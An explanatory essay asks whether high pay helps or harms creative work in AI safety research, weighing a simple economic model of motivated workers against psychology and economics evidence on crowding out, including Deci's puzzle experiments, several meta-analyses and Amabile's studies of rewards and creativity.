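# Does high pay help or harm creative work in AI safety research?

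## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Much of it is hands-on work with existing models. Researchers try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help, train it to refuse, or trace how its internal signals produce an answer (interpretability). A small part, called agent foundations, is mathematics about how idealised reasoners would behave. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by topic and found that, between 2020 and 2025, interpretability and other attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% of papers to 32.5%, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60% over the same period.

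Several kinds of employer pay for this work. The research groups listed in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) include companies such as Anthropic and Google, charities such as Redwood Research, university centres, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. People in the field call the companies that build the most capable models "labs". "Safety organisations" here means the charities, institutes and government bodies whose main work is reducing risks from AI. Newcomers often start in a fellowship. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, points them to MATS and SPAR, two programmes that match beginners with a mentor for a first project. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists many more that pay a stipend or cover costs.

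Original ideas matter here because nobody yet has a reliable method for controlling systems much more capable than the people who build them. Huo (2026) reports in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that some researchers worry safety measures are lagging behind the race to build such systems. Careful work with existing techniques helps, but the field also needs new ones, and few people are available to invent them. Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the lab staff who work on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

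The organisations that want these ideas compete for staff with very rich companies. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That researcher came from a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers, so the figure is not a guide to safety salaries, but it gives an idea of the competition a charity faces. Should the charity pay as much as it can, or would high pay harm the creative work it wants to fund?

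### Level, contingency and form

"High pay" combines three things that can have quite different effects. The first is the pay level, meaning the total a person gets regardless of results. The second is what the pay depends on, such as finishing a task or doing it well. The third is its form, which may be salary, bonus, equity (shares in the employer), a stipend, or a research budget.

How much researchers are paid is a separate question from how far their pay depends on results. Two researchers could each earn $200,000 in a year, one entirely as salary and the other as a $100,000 salary plus $100,000 awarded because a panel liked the year's results. An experiment on bonuses may therefore be a bad guide to what happens when an organisation raises salaries. Kim (2022), in *An Experimental Examination of Incentive and Sorting Effects of Pay-for-Performance*, notes that employers generally have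 more freedom over how they pay than over how much. This is presumably even more true of a charity competing with a lab for staff.

The form of pay matters partly because researchers value things other than cash. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that AI researchers also seek computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to work their own way. Schneier and Sanders cite studies in which industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% below those of comparable jobs that forbid it. By that figure, a safety organisation that lets its staff publish could offer about 80% of the salary at a rival that forbids publication and be equally attractive to researchers.

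Equity is contingent pay, but it depends on the company's value, which one researcher's work may barely affect. A safety researcher with shares in a lab gets richer when the lab's value rises, whether or not its models get safer.

### Interest and mission

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person does a task because the task itself is interesting or enjoyable. An extrinsic reward is money, a prize or recognition received for doing the task. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fang, Gerhart and Ledford, 2013) makes much the same distinction for the workplace and counts salary, benefits, incentives and promotions as extrinsic.

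Caring about the outcome is neither clearly intrinsic nor clearly extrinsic motivation. A researcher may find it tedious to read thousands of model transcripts but do it anyway because the work could help prevent a disaster. This is mission motivation, which means wanting the work to achieve its purpose. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, would class it as a self-endorsed kind of extrinsic motivation, since the person finds the activity worthwhile even if it is no fun. Economists tend to class it as intrinsic. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, write of the "intrinsic benefits" that drive doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge.

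"Crowding out" means a fall in intrinsic or mission motivation caused by an extrinsic reward. Much of the psychological evidence for it concerns interest in a task. An experiment showing that payment makes puzzles less fun does not show that payment makes anyone care less about preventing a catastrophe.

Creative work may well need both intrinsic motivation and a wish to help others (prosocial motivation, which is similar to mission motivation). Grant and Berry (2011) argue in *The Necessity of Others Is the Mother of Invention* that interest draws people to what is new, while the wish to help keeps them on ideas that somebody can use. In two field studies and a laboratory experiment, they found that intrinsic motivation was more strongly linked to independent ratings of creativity when prosocial motivation was high. Those studies were about motives, so they don't show how a raise would affect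 either one.

### Measuring creative output

Creative output is work that is both new and useful. Some version of this definition is by far the most common in the research literature, according to Simonton's *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012). But Grant and Berry cite several studies in which the novelty of ideas was unrelated to their usefulness. A study that measures only novelty could therefore show a gain from a pay scheme that made the work no more useful, or even less useful.

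The most direct way to measure creative work is to ask experts to judge it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers scored ideas from people and from a language model without knowing which were which. All the ideas were put into the same format and style, and the reviewers judged the model's more novel. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from people and from a model, and reviewers who didn't know the source scored the finished projects. After execution, scores for both novelty and effectiveness fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas now ranked higher. Neither study was about pay, but together they matter for judging one that is, because they show that experts who rate proposals can reach a different answer from experts who rate the completed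 work.

A second approach is to measure how rare or remote an idea is. Sarrazin (2026), in *Incentives and Creativity in Groups*, had groups of three invent two-word clues to a target word. Software scored originality as the distance in meaning between clue and target. A random word would score well on that measure, so it matters that Sarrazin also counted how many guesses another participant needed to find the target. Text-based measures of whole research papers have a similar flaw, because new terminology may be only superficially new, as *Unveiling Novelty Evolution in the field of Library and Information Science* (2026) points out.

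Patent counts are a poor measure of creative work in AI safety, even though an examiner has to accept that each invention is new, useful and not obvious. People mostly patent what they hope to sell or license. A safety organisation usually wants everyone to copy its ideas, so a patent count would miss most of its research.

The remaining measure is citations, which are easy to count but favour the wrong kind of novelty. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) says that citation-based evaluations tend to reward work that rearranges or consolidates existing knowledge over work that goes beyond it. In AI safety, differences in the size of subfields make this worse, because even a very good new idea in agent foundations has hardly any researchers who might cite it, while a new defence against attacks on chatbots has many.

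Researchers have tried to check the automatic measures against expert judgements and scientists' own reports of how novel their papers were. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) still calls the measures' validity a significant concern. For a question this specific, blind expert ratings of finished work seem the least bad option.

### Four routes from pay to output

Suppose a safety organisation raises its salaries and its work becomes more original, or less. The raise could have changed the motivation of existing staff. It could have changed who applies for and accepts jobs there, which is a selection effect because the results change without any individual behaving differently. It could also have changed who stays, or what people come to believe, for instance about how dangerous AI is and which problems deserve their time.

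Besley and Ghatak have a simple model that helps to keep the first two apart. A worker chooses an effort $e$, which is also the probability that a project succeeds, at a personal cost of $e^2/2$. The worker gets a fixed wage $w$ in any case, a bonus $b$ if the project succeeds, and a satisfaction worth $\theta$ from that success because the mission matters to them. The expected payoff is

$$e(b+\theta) + w - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

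and the worker does best by choosing $e = b + \theta$. Bonus and mission motivation are substitutes, so an employer with committed staff needs less of the bonus.

In this model, a higher fixed wage $w$ changes who accepts the job but not how hard a given person works. With no bonus, the payoff from the job is $w + \theta^2/2$, and a person accepts only if that exceeds their best outside offer, $u$. Raising $w$ therefore brings in less committed people, who have a lower $\theta$. It also brings in people with a higher $u$, who will often be the most able researchers if labs bid most for them.

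Besley and Ghatak take $\theta$ as given. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, lists this separation between money and motivation among the assumptions that can fail. If $\theta$ shrinks as the bonus grows, there is crowding out, but effort falls overall only when motivation drops by more than the bonus adds. Payment could make people care somewhat less and still get more work out of them. (Whether it would be more *original* work is another matter, since the model has one kind of effort and no originality in it.)

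Most laboratory experiments on pay and creativity test only motivation, because they assign people to a pay scheme at random and nobody can choose or leave. When Kim let participants pick their scheme in a later round, the gap in creative performance between performance pay and fixed pay grew.

Beliefs are harder to measure. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate AI research concentrates on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. This could be because companies hire people who already prefer those topics, because people who prefer other topics quit, because managers assign the work, or because staff slowly come to share their employer's view of what matters. The last would be mission drift, a gradual move of work or beliefs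 away from the stated purpose. The published papers would look the same in every case.

A hypothetical charity with ten researchers shows how the routes can have opposing effects. Each researcher produces, on average, one original and useful result every five years. Three leave each year for better-paid jobs, and their replacements produce nothing in their first year. The charity therefore has seven productive researchers, who together produce 1.4 results a year.

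Now suppose a donor funds a large raise, and only one person leaves each year, so nine are productive. Suppose the money also makes the work less enjoyable, and everyone's output falls by a tenth. The team still produces 1.62 results a year. The raise has harmed motivation but increased the team's output because fewer people leave.

A few years later, the raise has also changed who applies. If one of the nine came for the salary and prefers problems that look good on a CV to problems that reduce risk, the team's total falls to 1.44 useful results, still slightly better than before the raise. If there are two such people, the total is 1.26 and the raise has done harm. The total would also be 1.26 if the two were existing staff who had persuaded themselves to work on easier problems. If no donor funds the raise, and the charity pays for a 25% increase by shrinking from ten people to eight,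 the total is 1.26 before counting any change in commitment. More able recruits could raise any of these totals. Small changes in these made-up numbers can change whether the raise helps or harms, so evidence about only one of the ways pay affects the work settles very little.

### The experiment that would settle it

The ideal study would set pay at random for comparable safety researchers. It would advertise the same job at a higher or lower salary to different groups of applicants, then unexpectedly raise some of those hired at the lower salary to the higher one. The organisers would measure how pay affects a given person's work by comparing people who answered the same advertisement but now earn different amounts. To measure its effect on who is recruited, they would compare people who answered different advertisements but now earn the same. Everyone would receive a plain salary, so that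 pay differed only in amount, not in its form or in whether it depended on results. The organisers would record each person's views on AI risk at the start and every year afterwards, including for those who left. After five years, a panel that did not know anyone's pay or employer would rate the finished work separately for novelty and usefulness.

This study would be hard to do. Suppose 10% of researchers do something highly original in five years at ordinary pay, and high pay raises that to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need nearly 700 people in each group, several times the number on Olson's aeroplane. If the better-paid group earned $100,000 a year more, the extra salaries would come to about $350 million over the five years. Measuring originality on a finer scale, or randomly assigning stipends within a large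 fellowship, would make the study much cheaper.

No such trial has turned up, nor has any weaker study linking a safety researcher's pay to the originality of their work. The evidence has to come from other people, some of them very unlike safety researchers. Grant and Berry observe that most laboratory research on intrinsic motivation and creativity used children and college students making artistic products, and the link between the two was more consistent for art and writing than for business problems. Kim objects that typical experiments on rewards used riddles or titles for short stories. Studies of working scientists and inventors are more relevant because they involve real salaries and careers, but people usually choose their own jobs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of pay from the kind of person willing to take it.

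## Does payment weaken interest in work people already enjoy?

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci published evidence that paying people for a task they enjoy could reduce their enjoyment of it. Psychologists have since run well over a hundred experiments on the question, and these are the main scientific reason to suspect that high pay could weaken a researcher's interest in research. But nearly all of them rewarded people for one specific task and then stopped the rewards, whereas a salary continues and covers many tasks.

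### Puzzles, headlines and drawings

Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, reported two laboratory experiments with 24 students each and a field experiment with eight. In the best-known experiment, students spent three sessions, at least a day apart, arranging three-dimensional shapes to match pictures. Halfway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Psychologists call this the free-choice measure. Someone who keeps solving puzzles when nobody seems to be watching and there is nothing to gain is probably doing so out of interest.

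Nobody was paid in the first session. In the second, one group earned a dollar for each puzzle solved, while the other group heard nothing about payment. In the third, neither group was paid, and the experimenter told the group that had earned money that the budget had covered only one session. Those students spent much less time on the puzzles during their last break than during their first. They also lost interest relative to the unpaid group, though that difference was only marginally significant.

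Deci studied two teams of four headline writers at a student newspaper. One team got 50 cents a headline for three weeks, and then Deci said the money had run out. He treated speed as a sign of interest. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had been paid barely improved. Speed is an odd measure of interest, since a bored writer might also hurry. Huffman and Bognanno (2018) point out in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives* that nobody assessed the quality of the headlines. The remaining experiment repeated the puzzles with praise instead of money, and the students who heard praise kept their interest.

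Lepper, Greene and Nisbett tried something similar in 1973 with children and a drawing activity. They promised some of the children a "good player" award for drawing, gave others the award as a surprise afterward, and gave a comparison group nothing. Days later, the experimenters let the children choose what to do and timed how long they drew. The children who had been promised an award spent less time drawing than those who had received nothing, but the children who had received a surprise award showed no such drop. This suggests that the children lost interest because they had drawn *in order to* get the award, not because they received one.

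The puzzle experiment is very weak evidence by itself. Even Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), who work in the school of psychology that Deci founded, say in *Beyond Reinforcement* that a leading journal would probably not publish it today. When researchers later repeated the experiment directly, again with 24 undergraduates, interest declined in both groups and individual students varied greatly, so the results did not support Deci's conclusion. But the replication is weak evidence too. If payment lowers interest by 0.4 standard deviations, which is about what later reviews estimate, an experiment with twelve people in each group has roughly a 15% chance of detecting the effect. A reliable test would need about 100 people in each group.

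### Two explanations

Deci's explanation grew into cognitive evaluation theory, which starts from the idea that people need to feel competent and to feel that their actions are their own. Paying a student a dollar per puzzle can affect both feelings. The dollar gives the student an outside reason to work, so curiosity no longer seems to be why they do it. Psychologists in this tradition call this the controlling aspect of the reward. The dollar is also evidence that the student can solve the puzzle, which makes them feel competent and may increase their interest. This is called the informational aspect. According to the theory, a reward's effect depends on which aspect is more prominent to the recipient.

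Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, apply this to different kinds of reward. Payment for working on a task is controlling and gives people no information about their skill, so it should reduce interest. Payment for finishing is more controlling, but finishing a hard task is some evidence of skill. Payment for doing well is the most controlling and can also be the strongest sign of skill, so its effect should depend on the details. Payment that is unexpected or not tied to the task should do no harm, because nobody was working to get it. Deci found some support for this last prediction in 1972, when students who were paid just for showing up did not lose interest. A fixed salary is more like that payment than like a dollar per puzzle, although an employer who pays a salary does expect some work.

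The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have a different explanation, based on what an offer of money suggests to workers about the job. Employers often know things that a new worker does not, such as how tedious the work is. They have more reason to offer a bonus when the work is tedious, so a worker who sees a bonus may conclude that the job is tedious and enjoy it less, even without feeling pushed around. Huffman and Bognanno note that workers might draw other conclusions from performance pay, for example about the social value of the task or about whether people normally work hard at it without extra money.

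The two explanations have somewhat different implications for AI safety. If payment weakens interest because people take it as a sign that the work is dull, a bonus would probably have little effect on someone who has spent five years on interpretability and already knows whether it is interesting. It might affect a newcomer to a fellowship more. If payment weakens interest by making people feel controlled, experience offers less protection, since an expert can resent a bonus scheme as much as anyone. Where labs already pay researchers very large sums, a high salary offer presumably reflects competition for staff, so it would be strange to take it as a sign that the research is dull. Neither explanation gives a strong reason to expect that a large, unconditional salary would make research less interesting.

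### Effort while the money lasts, and afterwards

Besley and Ghatak's model can be adapted to show what crowding out does to effort. Let $p$, the pay for each unit of effort, replace the bonus, and let $m$, the enjoyment a person gets from each unit, replace mission motivation. The best choice of effort is then

$$e = p + m(p)$$

where $m(p)$ allows for the possibility that payment changes enjoyment.

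Suppose that $m$ is 10 without payment, so effort is also 10. Someone then offers pay of 3 per unit, and crowding out reduces $m$ to 8. Effort rises to 11, because the money adds 3 and the lost enjoyment takes away only 2. If the payments stop and the enjoyment does not return, effort drops to 8. With stronger crowding out, $m$ might fall to 6, and effort would then be 9 with the payments and 6 after they end. While they last, the payments raise effort only if $m$ stays above 7, because at 7 the lost enjoyment cancels the 3 that the money adds.

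Deci's design compares people at the last stage, after payment stops, when effort is 8 or 6 in the paid group and 10 in the group that was never paid. Either result would indicate crowding out. But an employer who intends to keep paying wants to know whether effort will be 11 or 9 while the pay continues, and can't learn that from the last stage. Constança Esteves-Sorenson, an economist who has studied these experiments, explained to Madrian in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* that researchers withdraw the money because its appeal can hide any loss of enjoyment while people are still earning it. Withdrawal is therefore a sensible way to measure enjoyment but a bad way to predict how someone will work in a permanent job.

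A salary is even less like the payments in these experiments, because it isn't paid per unit of effort. A raise from $100,000 to $200,000 leaves $p$ at zero, so it would reduce effort only if the size of the salary reduced enjoyment. Experiments that pay a dollar per puzzle can't test whether it does.

Small performance payments may be riskier than large ones. If any payment cuts $m$ from 10 to 6, then pay of 3 gives an effort of 9, compared with 10 for no pay, while pay of 5 gives 11. Huffman and Bognanno describe experiments by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini with roughly this pattern. In the laboratory, people with low performance pay did worse than those with none, and those with higher performance pay did better. Low pay also hurt performance in a field test where people collected donations for charity.

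Another problem with taking the money away is that people may resent it. Someone who expects a dollar per puzzle and then hears that the budget has run out may feel cheated and stop making an effort. An effort of 8 after the payments end could mean that enjoyment fell to 8, or that enjoyment stayed at 10 and resentment reduced effort by 2.

### What the experiments add up to

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They expressed each result as the difference in average interest between rewarded and unrewarded people, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. An effect of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person showed less interest than about 66% of unrewarded people.

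Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, followed much the same procedure with 142 randomised laboratory experiments from published articles. These are the effects on free-choice behaviour after the rewards had ended:

| Reward | Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
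| For doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Unexpected | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Not linked to the task | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two columns agree closely, but they presumably share many of the older experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The results roughly match the predictions of cognitive evaluation theory. Rewards promised for doing something reduced people's later interest in it, unexpected rewards made no difference, and praise increased interest.

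The row most relevant to salaries is the one for rewards with no link to the task. Its estimate of −0.14 is one of the least certain, coming from only seven experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.11. These experiments therefore give no clear evidence that unconditional payment reduces interest, but they do not rule out an effect as large as that of a promised reward. Lehtivuori's estimate is slightly positive, which is mildly reassuring.

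An experiment by Murayama and colleagues, which Ryan and colleagues describe, comes closer to separating the amount of money from the conditions attached to it. Adults played an enjoyable stopwatch game inside a brain scanner. One group knew they would earn money for each success, and the other received a comparable sum by surprise at the end. In free periods afterwards, the first group chose to play less than the second. Since both groups received similar sums, the amount of money can't explain the difference.

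Praise had a benefit of 0.43 for college students, but only 0.11 for children, which was not significant. In the five experiments that varied how people gave praise, it increased interest when it was informative and reduced interest by 0.44 when it felt like pressure. A research manager who praises people to push them harder might do as much damage to their interest as a bonus would.

The largest loss of interest in the 1999 analysis, −0.88, came from six experiments in which pay depended on performance and at least some people got less than the maximum. Deci and colleagues say this is the kind of performance pay people typically meet in real life, which is a concern for safety organisations that want to award bonuses for the best research. However, those experiments compared people who had learned that they did poorly with people who had received no feedback. In three other experiments,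 the unrewarded people got the same bad news as the rewarded ones, and the reward made no significant difference. Perhaps much of the harm came from the bad news, though three experiments are too few to be sure. Either way, people in a real bonus scheme get the bad news along with the money.

The effects are much weaker when researchers ask people how interesting they found the task. By this measure, the 1999 analysis found an effect of −0.15 for payment for working on a task, −0.17 for payment for finishing it, and essentially none for payment for doing well. Lehtivuori found that payment for doing well slightly increased reported interest, by 0.11. So people who had received rewards chose to do less of the activity but said they liked it nearly as much. They may have lost interest but reported it inaccurately. Or they might still enjoy the puzzles but feel it would be foolish to do them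 for nothing after being paid a dollar for each.

Whatever the cause, the loss of interest does not seem to fade right away. Among children, Deci and colleagues found it at least as strong in experiments that waited a week or more to measure interest as in those that measured it sooner. A week is still very short compared with a career.

In eleven experiments that measured free choice and included both interesting and dull tasks, rewards reduced interest in the interesting tasks by 0.68 but had no significant effect on interest in the dull ones, where there was little to lose. Much AI safety research involves chores, such as cleaning data or reading through transcripts, and paying extra for these seems unlikely to reduce interest in them.

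### The dispute over the numbers

In 1994, Cameron and Pierce pooled much of the same literature as the 1999 analysis and concluded that rewards do not, overall, reduce intrinsic motivation. They told teachers there was no reason to resist incentive systems and recommended abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. In 1996, Eisenberger and Cameron went further and called the harm from rewards largely a myth. When critics objected, Cameron and Pierce replied that complaints would not change the results and that a serious critic would have to reanalyse the data.

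Deci, Koestner and Ryan went through Cameron and Pierce's analysis study by study and listed what they regarded as mistakes. Cameron and Pierce had discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers, while Deci, Koestner and Ryan discarded about 4%. Cameron and Pierce had also left out unpublished dissertations and counted some measurements taken while the rewards were still available, when money and interest both affect behaviour. In one case, each young child in their comparison group had been alone in a room with an experimenter who deliberately ignored them. Those children unsurprisingly showed little interest in the activity afterwards, which made the rewarded children seem more interested by comparison.

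Another complaint was that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. But when Deci and colleagues put the dull tasks back into their own analysis, every significant loss of free-choice interest remained. The disagreement about behaviour must therefore come mostly from other choices, such as which comparison groups to use and which results to drop.

The two sides never differed much on how rewards affect self-reported interest. The 1999 analysis found that all rewards taken together had no significant effect on it, and that tangible rewards lowered it by only 0.07. Cameron and Pierce could fairly cite such figures. Deci and colleagues would answer that an average across praise, prizes and payments is nearly meaningless, because it depends mainly on how many experiments studied each kind of reward. That seems right, and it also makes any single figure for the effect of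 "rewards" on motivation misleading.

Ryan and colleagues treat the 1999 analysis as the standard reference and say that it met no significant challenge. Lehtivuori calls the matter unsettled and notes that Cameron and colleagues again reached a substantially different conclusion in 2001. Deci's side has the stronger argument about promised rewards and later behaviour, partly because it published its reasons for treating each study differently. But even a careful reanalysis is limited by the small size of the original experiments.

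### Output, quality and disappointment

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and found two general problems. The typical sample was only about 15 people, and no test reported all three of the measures researchers had used, which were time spent on the task, amount produced and speed. Suppose someone who used to solve ten puzzles in 20 minutes now solves ten in 15. Measured by time spent, their interest has dropped by a quarter, but their output is the same and their speed has risen by a third. A researcher who reported only the time would conclude that payment had done harm.

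They then ran their own experiment, in which people volunteered to taste and rate cookies for what they thought was ordinary market research. The researchers treated volunteering as evidence that people would enjoy the task. One group learned at the start of the first session that it would earn 75 cents per cookie, and at the start of the second that the payments had ended. A comparison group was never paid. In the first session, the paid group rated 62% more cookies than the comparison group and worked 29% faster. After the payments stopped, it still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster. It spent a little less time on the task, but that difference was not significant.

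Quality did seem to suffer. Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian that people who had lost their payments appeared to fill in their evaluations more carelessly, which fits the idea that they were annoyed. The evidence for this is only suggestive. A third group knew from the start that it would be paid in the first session but not the second, and payment did not harm its performance either.

The cookie experiment is good evidence that crowding out is harder to produce than the textbooks imply. But it has an obvious weakness as a guide to research jobs, since eating cookies is pleasant but takes no persistence or skill. People might also stay interested in cookies under conditions that would make them lose interest in mathematics.

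Huffman and Bognanno got a different result in a real job. A start-up hired 39 people for an afternoon, at $18 an hour, to persuade visitors at a street festival to sign up for a mobile payment service. After about an hour, 20 of them, chosen at random, learned that they would get an extra $5 per sign-up for the next hour only. During that hour they signed up more visitors than the other workers did. After the bonus ended, their output declined and eventually fell below that of the workers who had never had it.

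The model predicts this pattern when $m$ falls to 8, with effort rising during the payments and then dropping below its old level. Fatigue would produce the same pattern, but a follow-up survey found little sign of it, and some workers reported that the experience had lowered their motivation. Disappointment seems a less likely cause than in Deci's experiment, because everyone knew in advance that the bonus would last an hour. A minority of workers said that the bonus had raised their motivation. The losses were largest among the more conscientious workers, who are presumably the kind a research organisation wants to hire. However, that analysis was exploratory, and the experiment had only 39 participants.

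Economists have also studied the total effect of payment on performance while the payment lasts. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) gathers 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals and converts them to partial correlations, which range from −1 to 1. It then corrects for publication bias, the tendency for researchers and journals to favour clear and expected results.

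The simplest version of the correction uses the fact that small studies give noisy estimates. A noisy study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if significant results are easier to publish, the noisier studies in print will report larger effects. Cala and colleagues fitted a line of the form

$$\text{reported effect} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{standard error}$$

The slope $\beta$ measures how much the reported effects grow as studies get noisier, which is a sign of bias. The intercept $\alpha$ is the expected effect in a perfectly precise study. The slope was clearly positive and the intercept was close to zero, and more elaborate methods gave similar results. In field experiments, the corrected effect of money on performance was zero or tiny in every setting examined. In laboratory experiments, it was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14.

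This result is hard to reconcile with the economists' view that incentives reliably make people work harder, but it doesn't show that crowding out is rare. If $p$ is 3 and $m$ falls from 10 to 7, effort stays at 10, so an experimenter sees no effect of pay even though enjoyment has fallen substantially. The result would look the same if people ignored the money. Cala and colleagues also suggest that thinking about rewards may distract people from their work, and that inconsistent measures of performance may hide real effects. Their studies cover school grades, blood donations, games and jobs, which makes a nearly uniform zero more surprising.

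According to Cala and colleagues, no earlier meta-analysis from psychology had corrected for publication bias. In psychology, the bias could run the other way, towards dramatic losses of motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan partly guarded against it by including dissertations, which students have to write up whatever they find, while Lehtivuori used only peer-reviewed articles. An estimated effect of around −0.4 on free-choice behaviour is therefore probably somewhat exaggerated, but there is no good way to tell by how much.

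For researchers, the quality of the work matters more than how hard they work. In a 2014 meta-analysis of performance at school and work, Cerasoli and colleagues concluded that incentives are better at predicting the quantity of what people do than its quality, and that intrinsic motivation is the better predictor of quality. In the first example in the model, effort rises from 10 to 11 but $m$ drops from 10 to 8, so quality would fall if it depends mostly on $m$. A safety researcher in that position would write more papers, each a bit worse. This evidence concerns quality in general, but psychologists such as Teresa Amabile have studied creativity more directly.

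### Enjoyment among people with paid jobs

The experiments above all lasted hours or weeks. Researchers have had to rely mostly on surveys to study people who have been paid for several years to do work they like. Surveys cover more relevant people but cannot show what caused what.

Lehtivuori combined 42 samples of workers from 35 published articles. People with higher base salaries reported slightly more intrinsic motivation, with a correlation of 0.19. For performance pay, the average correlation was 0.05, which was not significant, and it varied widely between studies. Where workers felt that performance pay was meant to control them, the correlation was −0.10.

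The correlation between base salary and motivation is the only figure in this literature that directly concerns salary in real jobs. It is positive, while a critic of high pay would expect it to be negative. But salary accounts for less than 4% of the variation in motivation, and the correlation could easily arise for other reasons. Senior jobs tend to be both better paid and more interesting, and people who love their work may be promoted more often.

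Open source software, which anyone may use and modify, is a closer parallel to AI safety. Its developers often enjoy the work or believe in the project, and some are paid a salary for what others do for free. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined 41 studies of contributors to open source and similar projects. People who earned more from their contributions, or cared more about earning, tended to enjoy the work more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if money drove out enjoyment. The correlation was 0.21 across 11 samples, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.34.

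Money was also associated with more effort, with a correlation of 0.25, almost the same as the 0.24 for enjoyment. Actual payment had a stronger link to effort (0.34) than the hope or desire for money (0.17). Omidmand and Nosratabadi think this is largely because employees can contribute during working hours, while volunteers have to find a free evening. Safety researchers surely benefit in the same way when they are paid enough not to need another job, though this benefit is easy to overlook.

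A selection effect can produce a positive correlation between money and enjoyment even if payment makes everyone enjoy the work less. For example, keen volunteers might rate their enjoyment at 9 out of 10 and casual ones at 5. If a company hires the keen ones and the salary lowers their enjoyment to 7, a survey would show that employees enjoy the work more than volunteers, by 7 to 5, even though each employee enjoys it two points less than before. Omidmand and Nosratabadi acknowledge that their correlations cannot rule out crowding out within individuals, and they recommend following the same contributors before and after they start to earn money.

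Omidmand and Nosratabadi also tested whether enjoyment predicts effort less well where money is available, as it should if money displaces enjoyment as a motive. The correlation was 0.10 where money was available and 0.51 where it was not. But three of the four samples without money came from a single article, and Omidmand and Nosratabadi rightly say that this comparison is not a valid test. Overall, their analysis makes severe crowding out in open source look less likely, though a moderate loss of enjoyment is still possible. A very large loss should have been enough to cancel out the selection of keen people.

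### What survives

The evidence supports reasonably well Deci's narrow claim that people who do something interesting for a promised reward tend to choose it less often once the reward is gone. The true effect is probably smaller than the published average, and some of it may reflect annoyance or a sense that the work is no longer worth doing for free, rather than lost interest. There is very little evidence for the broader claim that paying people well makes them stop enjoying their work.

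For a safety organisation, this makes the way it pays more worrying than the amount. A bonus for each paper would be the closest equivalent of Deci's dollar per puzzle. A fellowship stipend is less similar because it usually doesn't depend on results, but it does end after a few months. Former fellows who keep thinking about AI safety in their own time would be like the students who picked up the puzzles during the last break, when they were no longer being paid. Unexpectedly withdrawing payment seems to have harmed the quality of the cookie ratings, so a fellowship would do better to say clearly at the start when the money will stop. A permanent researcher whose salary rises doesn't face a similar test, because the pay continues.

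There is much less evidence on mission motivation. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello with toddlers about 20 months old, who readily helped an adult by picking up dropped objects. Some got a toy each time they helped, and these children later helped less often than those who had received praise or no response. This is weak evidence about adults who chose a career because they fear a catastrophe. They have thought about their reasons and know that everyone needs an income, and a raise does not remove the danger they are worried about.

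## Does paying for results make the results more creative?

A researcher who enjoys their work slightly less might still do more original work if money makes them try harder. Psychologists and economists have tested this by paying some people for results and others a flat sum, then having someone score what each group produced. The findings conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks and in what people had to do to earn the money. Most of the experiments test pay that depends on results, so a high fixed salary is more like the comparison group's flat sum than the "rewarded" group's pay.

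### Amabile's claim

The psychologist Teresa Amabile did the most to spread the view that expected rewards make people less creative. In a 1986 experiment, she and two colleagues asked children to make up a story to go with a picture book. All the children got to take photographs with an instant camera, but some had first promised to tell the story in return for using it. Judges rated these children's stories as less creative than the others'. Both groups got to use the camera, so the bargain must have made the difference. A year earlier, Amabile had asked young writers to think about their reasons for writing. Those who spent a few minutes thinking about reasons such as money and reputation then wrote less creative poems than those who did not.

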